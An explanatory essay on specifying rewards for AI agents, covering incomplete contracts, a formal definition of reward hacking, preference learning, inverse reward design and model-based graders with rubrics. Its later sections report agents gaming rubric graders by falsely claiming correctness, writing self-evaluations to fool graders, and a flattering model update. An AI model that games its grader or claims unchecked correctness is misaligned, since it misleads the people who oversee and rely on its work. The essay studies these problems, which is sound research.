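Employers sometimes do better by leaving a term out of a contract, even when they could easily include it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) argues that many employees receive fixed wages partly because employers can measure only some of their tasks. A teacher with a bonus for test scores will shift time from creative problem-solving to test practice. Scores rise, but the school cannot measure what it has lost. If the loss is large enough, a smaller bonus or a plain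 salary is better for the school, even though the test accurately measures what it covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite other economists' example of a garage that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which encouraged them to mislead customers about which repairs they needed.

For a self-driving car, they suggest rewarding speed less than would otherwise be best, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers still has some effect. This advice is less suited to an agent that starts from nothing, a limit they don't discuss. Such an agent learns nothing without a reward, and it lacks the professional pride, interest in the pupils or fear of dismissal that keeps a salaried teacher teaching. A weak reward makes more sense for an agent that already behaves reasonably, such as a chatbot or a robot that has imitated people. Meta's chatbot, for example, lost far less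 helpfulness with a small weight on users' hearts than with a larger one.

### Why people cope with vague instructions

A parent can tell a babysitter to "get them to school safely" and expect it to happen. Because people manage with such instructions every day, the gaps that remain in a reward function might seem harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why people manage with incomplete instructions. In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase. The contract contains an implied term about breakages, which the worker knows from living among other people. Someone who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. The worker can also tell when the term doesn't apply. If the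 boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, few people will object to a broken vase. The babysitter's success is therefore evidence that shared norms and penalties supplement the instruction, and an agent that has only the instruction can't count on the same result.

Even so, the objection is largely right about vagueness in the narrow sense. Reasonable people could accept or reject a borderline shirt, so misjudging it does little harm. Training does push shirts towards the borderline, because a pass-or-fail reward gives the robot no reason to fold better than the pass mark requires, but even the worst gap that passes is still borderline.

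Unmeasured effects have no such floor. The score can stay the same while the ridge between the points grows or the family's bill for after-school care doubles. If hitting the vase saves the robot a second, the robot will hit it whether it is worth $5 or $5,000.

### When a higher score can't mean a worse result

A designer might hope that a reward function only has to be nearly right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when improving a proxy can never lower the true return. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

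J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and any policy with a higher proxy return than another has at least as high a true return.

Their main theorem shows that when an agent may use any policy, including one that chooses actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend on one step at a time. It also assumes that some reward of this form expresses what people truly want.

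Randomness is what makes the condition so strict. Consider three ways of doing the school run, with invented scores:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three policies correctly. A fourth policy, which drives carefully with probability 0.55 and otherwise stays parked, scores 0.55 on both measures. It is actually better than the hurried policy, but the proxy ranks it lower. The same reversal occurs if the proxy scores the hurried policy at 0.501 and the probability of driving carefully is between 0.5 and 0.501. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that make a new random choice at every step.

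So any mismatch that changes the ranking of policies, however small, makes a proxy hackable, but the theorem doesn't measure the damage. In the example, switching to the hurried policy because of its higher proxy score can lower the true return by at most 0.1. In general, if the two returns never differ by more than ε for any policy, raising the proxy can lower the true return by at most 2ε, since the proxy may overrate the new policy by ε and underrate the old one by ε. A small mismatch therefore does little damage if it is small for every policy, but designers can usually check only the behaviour they have already seen, which may not include a fold that hides tangled sleeves from the camera.

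Restricting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, does not restore the guarantee. Restricting it to a finite list of policies helps. As long as the policies on the list don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A small change in a room's value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that counts every room equally is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the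 kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. Even an unhackable proxy may produce poor results, since a robot rewarded only for the attic and bedroom has no reason to clean the kitchen.

The researchers concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never find, such as one in which an agent learning to wash dishes also solves climate change. A hackable proxy can also be harmless in practice if training stops early or stays close to behaviour that people have checked, so they recommend limiting the available policies or the optimisation. They warn against drawing strong conclusions, but suggest that if the reward for a narrow task such as folding laundry is a proxy for everything the household values, the theorem applies to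 it, however precisely a good fold is described.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and proposes that hacking has occurred when the true return falls below a threshold. In the form given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is closer to how people judged the real cases. Many families in Boston preferred the old timetable to the optimised one, and OpenAI preferred its previous model to the flattering update. They made these comparisons without a formula for the true return, and the definition doesn't provide one.

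### What a gap costs in each case

A flawed definition is easiest to correct in the case of folding. The shirts usually belong to one household, anyone can look at the result, and a bad fold can be redone. A designer can start with a rough definition and add a condition when a shirt comes out with its collar buried.

School transport affects thousands of households whose interests conflict. More exact wording can't settle whose interests should come first, so a district needs a vote or a consultation as well as a cost function. The timing of public review also matters. Boston's families saw the new start times months before they would have taken effect, while the district could still withdraw the plan. Louisville discovered its errors when children were already on the buses, so it could repair the routes but was too late to prevent the first evening's problems.

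A driving reward also affects many people, and some of the harm is permanent. The end of a trip reveals little about how the car drove, because a car that narrowly missed a cyclist arrives looking the same as one that drove well. Revising the reward after each failure does not help anyone the car has already hit. People therefore have to set the main priorities before the car drives, although Hart's argument suggests that they can specify only a few with confidence. Regulators can add others later, much as a court fills gaps in a contract.

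In customer service, the company and the customer may want different things from the same conversation. A shop can check its records immediately and reverse a mistaken refund, but it can't take back advice that a customer has acted on, and the customer may never learn that the advice was wrong.

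## Learning the objective from people instead of writing it down

A parent can usually point to the neater of two folded shirts, even without being able to say how many centimetres apart the sleeves may be. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward function from people's choices, from the imperfect rewards they write and from the state in which they leave a room. More recently, they have used AI models that understand ordinary language as judges. Each approach settles some of the six questions that a written definition must settle and leaves the rest to raters, graders or users.

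### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a standard algorithm trained it to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's attempts. A person picked the better clip, called the two equal or said that they couldn't be compared.
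3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the choices collected so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards predicted for two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to a clip of a robot laying a sleeve flat and 1 to a clip of it dragging the sleeve. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses the first clip, training widens the gap between the rewards a little. If they choose the second, training narrows the gap with a correction nearly three times as strong, because the model predicted that choice was less likely. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the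 prediction to 0.71.

Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. From these comparisons, the agents learned most of the tasks, and on some they did better than agents trained on the true reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which the researchers did not know how to write a reward for. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same formula is the standard basis for the reward models now used to train chatbots.

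With comparisons, the designer no longer has to write down a limit for the sleeves. But Liu points out in the course notes *Reward Learning* that the formula for learning from comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A person who chooses between two crumpled shirts shows which is less crumpled, but not that both should fail, so a designer who needs a pass mark still has to choose one. The choice of pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model may learn only coarse distinctions if every rejected answer is obviously bad.

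Comparisons show how much each part of the reward matters only when people are torn between the options. Suppose every parent prefers a late arrival at school to a crash. The formula approaches 100% agreement only as the gap between the two rewards grows without limit, so the size of the learned crash penalty depends on how tightly the designer constrains the reward model, not on the parents' answers. To find out whether the penalty should be above 2, the level at which the careful policy beat the hurried one, the designer would have to ask parents to compare whole series of drives, such as a hundred mornings with five late arrivals and a hundred with two late arrivals and a crash.

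The raters now answer the other questions. Their taste replaces the designer's, so if they like flattery, the reward model learns to reward it. They judge only what happens during the clip, and hardly any two-second clip from a five-minute fold would show that the collar has ended up underneath.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) keep the written reward but don't take it literally. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay on dirt paths where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't mention lava. When the robot meets lava, the straight route across it scores best.

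The researchers treat Alice's reward as a clue to what she intended, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot's inference works in four steps:

1. It considers many rewards that Alice might have intended.
2. For each one, it works out how good the behaviour produced by her written reward would have been on the terrain she expected.
3. It raises the probability of the candidates that make her written reward a sensible choice, compared with others she could have written.
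4. It chooses the route whose worst score, across a sample of the probable candidates, is highest.

In symbols, if w is the intended reward and w̃ the written one, the chance that Alice writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × average value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the expected terrain),

where β stands for how good she is at designing rewards.

Suppose each move costs 1 point. The straight route takes six moves and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes ten. Alice may have intended a lava square to be worth 0, −20 or +20. There was no lava where she tested the robot, so all three values explain her written reward equally well. The straight route scores −6, −46 or +34, while the detour always scores −10. The robot compares the worst cases, −46 and −10, and takes the detour.

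In small simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot crossed lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when her reward relied on a program that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The program could label lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The inference also became harder because it used the program's labels instead of the raw readings.

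Inverse reward design partly solves the problem of unmeasured effects, since it lets the robot identify things the designer never considered, but not whether they are good or bad. The robot would have walked around the unfamiliar squares even if each had held treasure worth 20 points, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. Caution can also keep the robot from moving at all, like the parked car. When it compares every plan with staying at its starting point, it tends to stay there whenever it is very uncertain. In the researchers' tests, comparing plans with typical behaviour on the familiar terrain worked best.

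The method cannot correct a mistake that was already present during testing, because it assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tried it. If every test shirt had a ridge across the front and the written reward ignored ridges, the robot would conclude that ridges are probably acceptable. Thresholds and weights for familiar things therefore stay as the designer wrote them. Exceptions go back to the designer as questions, and the researchers expected this step to be the key to using the method.

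### Reading preferences from a room

A robot that carries boxes across a room will break a vase in its path if the reward doesn't mention vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that the state of the room is evidence of what people care about. People have been living there, and the vase is still whole. If they hadn't cared about it, somebody would probably have knocked it over.

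The robot works backwards from the room as it finds it. It simulates what Alice, who lives there, might have done beforehand under different rewards and looks for the reward that makes the present room most likely. It then adds the result to the reward for its own task:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × written reward.

Consider a simplified case with two candidate objectives, one in which Alice cares about the vase and one in which she doesn't. If she cares, the vase is certain to be intact. If she doesn't, it has only a 20% chance of surviving her walks through the room. Starting from even odds, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. If the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it intact and the probability stays at 0.5.

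Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The robot walked around the vase in the middle of the room. It also worked out from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and from a used battery that she wanted a toy train to keep running. Two other methods, which penalised the robot for changing things, did neither job reliably. One of them made the robot break the train immediately so that the train would stay in the same place. But when the vase was far from Alice's usual route, the new method made the robot walk through it, as the calculation above suggests.

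The researchers say their method makes some unrealistic assumptions, because it requires the robot to already know how its world works and which features of it could matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both kinds of knowledge with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, and a simulated robot then reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of the skill being performed.

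A robot can infer some of the unmeasured effects that matter from the state of a room, without anyone listing them, provided that people have had to make an effort to keep the room as it is. It can infer much less about a task that nobody has done yet. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of a messy room, where the inferred reward won't favour cleanliness even though Alice may have just asked the robot to clean. They write that the robot would ideally ask her. In their experiments, they simply added the inferred reward to the specified one, so the designer had to choose another weight, λ.

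### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

All of these methods infer a reward from evidence, and more than one reward always fits that evidence. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes no action better than another.

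Suppose a car learns by watching a father drive his daughter to school along a back road. He may want to save time, avoid a dangerous junction or pass a bakery. The car can't tell which until something changes. If the bakery closes and he keeps to the same road, for example, the car can rule out the bakery. Watching people in more situations removes some of the ambiguity. To remove more, researchers commonly add assumptions until one reward is left, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). For instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) picks the reward that scores the demonstrations furthest above some behaviour that the designer assumes is much worse.

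Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper ambiguity that no amount of watching removes. A person's behaviour depends on what the person wants and on how well the person plans, and an observer sees only the result. Suppose the father is late every Monday. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants to be punctual but underestimates the traffic on Mondays.
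- He wants exactly what he does, including being late on Mondays.
- He wants nothing in particular and drives by habit.
- He wants the opposite of what he does and always chooses the worst action for his aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, would favour the wrong explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a full record of the father's behaviour, a few more lines of code can produce any of the last three explanations. The sensible one takes more, because it has to describe his particular misjudgement. Reversing both his aims and his planning in the sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so a reward for being late is about as simple as a reward for being punctual. The argument is partly informal, since the length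 of a program depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from behaviour alone. Methods that learn a reward from people are still useful because they already assume that people usually choose what is better for them and make mistakes at random. That assumption fails when people keep making the same mistake. If raters never notice a sleeve bunched up inside a shirt, a reward model will treat bunched sleeves as harmless, and more ratings will only make it more confident. Interpreting a rating also requires an assumption. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), people reward or punish a robot by how well it did relative to what they expected,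 so the same fold may earn approval from one person and a complaint from another.

### Models that know what "fold the laundry" means

Perhaps nobody needs to write those assumptions down. A current AI model can describe a well-folded shirt, state that a poncho has no sleeves, and infer that the father probably wants to be on time. Its training data includes a great deal of human writing about what people want and the mistakes they make, which provides evidence that behaviour alone doesn't. The model can also supply many of the implied terms that make incomplete contracts workable between people. This knowledge may well be enough for an agent that only has to carry out a request.

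Reinforcement learning requires more of a learned reward model, because the model has to grade thousands of attempts and the agent trains on those grades. Liu warns that this training moves the agent towards situations where a learned reward is least reliable. A model that grades ordinary shirts correctly may still misgrade the strange ones that an agent discovers.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, grade robots' performance with uneven accuracy. *RoboReward* (2026) compared grades from 22 of these models with labels that people had checked. Even the leading general-purpose models had large gaps in accuracy, which varied across robots and scenes. The most accurate was a much smaller model trained specifically for grading. Robots trained with more accurate graders also performed better, but even small grading errors could impair training.

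Choosing the better of two images should be easier. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), Gemini-2.0-Flash chose correctly more than 70% of the time on every task, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers constructed the correct answers themselves, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people. Newer models may also do better. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) showed small models each pair in both orders, and they chose the second image at least 80% of the time on each of four simulated robot tasks. The second image was correct in only half the cases, so a model that does this can be right at most about 70% of the time, assuming it calls few pairs equal.

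The same researchers found a safe way to use a poor grader. They turned its choices into a potential, as in the bonuses that reward a school car for getting closer to the school, and kept a separate reward for finishing the task. Even when the grader's choices were close to random, the agents did no worse than with the finishing reward alone, while a rival method without this protection did worse. But the protection requires a trustworthy reward for finishing, which folding lacks.

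For written answers, designers often give the grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. A model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is the mark and w the weight. Suppose a shop's rubric for the question about the car seat gives 3 points for checking the list of compatible cars, 2 for a correct answer and 1 for politeness. A polite, wrong answer earns 1/6. If it adds that it has checked the list, and the grader believes this, it earns 4/6.

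Agents trained with rubrics do learn to claim that their answers are correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model regraded such an agent's answers with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims of correctness, and the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, all eight of the agent's answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones on those questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts earlier reports of agents that wrote long self-evaluations to fool the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding that agents can meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls, and tries to repair the rubric before training begins.

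*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what goes wrong with a simple sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias may favour long answers, flattery or claims of correctness, and gaming occurs when training increases these features instead of quality. To detect this, somebody has to know the true quality. Christiano and colleagues could check their agents' progress against the real scores in Atari games, but a folded shirt has no such score.

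*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model as a substitute. Every 20 training steps, both the training grader and the stronger model mark the agent's answers to unfamiliar questions. If one grader always marks higher by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the agent is learning to exploit its own grader. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger model "is not ground truth". If the agent finds a trick that works on both graders, both scores rise together and the gap doesn't expose it. People can inspect a sample of the answers, but they then apply the unwritten standard that the rubric was supposed to replace.

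A rubric states how much each part counts, and the grading model decides borderline cases without a numerical threshold. An effect that the rubric doesn't mention doesn't change the score, even if the model would have recognised it as important. So the model's broad understanding helps most when the designer leaves it some discretion, but this also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the model.

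### When to ask

An agent that isn't sure what somebody wants can ask. Christiano and colleagues measured how much human time this takes during training. Their contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours for a whole task, although people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Choosing which questions to ask was harder. The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse. Disagreement shows that the answer is uncertain, but learning the answer may not improve the agent's behaviour. The researchers would have preferred to choose questions by how useful the answers would be.

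The same reasoning applies once the agent is at work. Suppose a robot estimates a 10% chance that it has the household's preferred fold wrong, and refolding a shirt takes three minutes. For one shirt, guessing adds an average of 18 seconds of refolding, which is less than a 30-second interruption. For a pile of 20 shirts it adds an average of six minutes, so the robot should ask before it starts. Breaking a vase can't be undone, so even a 1% chance of breaking one may justify a question. Asking settles how to fold the shirts, but someone still has to decide how many seconds of folding an interruption is worth, which adds a new weight to the reward.

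A driver often has no time to ask. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 to 69 metres in the 3 to 5 seconds that a contractor took to compare two clips. Even a car that can wait may act on a wrong answer, as the Waymo car in Austin did when it asked about the school bus and then drove on.

Agents can also learn to ask too many questions or too few. Cursor's coding model used questions to avoid risky edits, while the AI developers that Sierra tested hardly asked any. If the reward ignores the user's time, an agent can avoid mistakes by asking questions without losing any reward, but if every question is heavily penalised, it does better by guessing, even when a wrong guess could break the vase.

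### Guidance that leaves room for judgement

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 relies less on detailed rules and more on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this is because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The approach resembles a law that requires only reasonable care.

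According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody foresaw, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. When a request is unclear, the model should try to cover the likely meanings, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

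Of the six questions, the Spec is clearest about whose judgement counts. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both. Users' judgement also governs some effects on other people. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override the instruction to control side effects, though limits on serious harm remain.

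The Spec leaves exceptions to the model. It now includes an instruction not to get around a prohibition indirectly, which seems to cover the airline passenger who upgrades a ticket to change the flight. But the model still has to decide whether the airline meant to prohibit the result or only the direct route to it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases like this.

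Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them on the values. In tests OpenAI published for an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Such scores are easiest to interpret where the guidance has a definite answer. Where it requires judgement, someone has to decide what good judgement would have been in each test case, and two careful graders may disagree about cases like the passenger's ticket.
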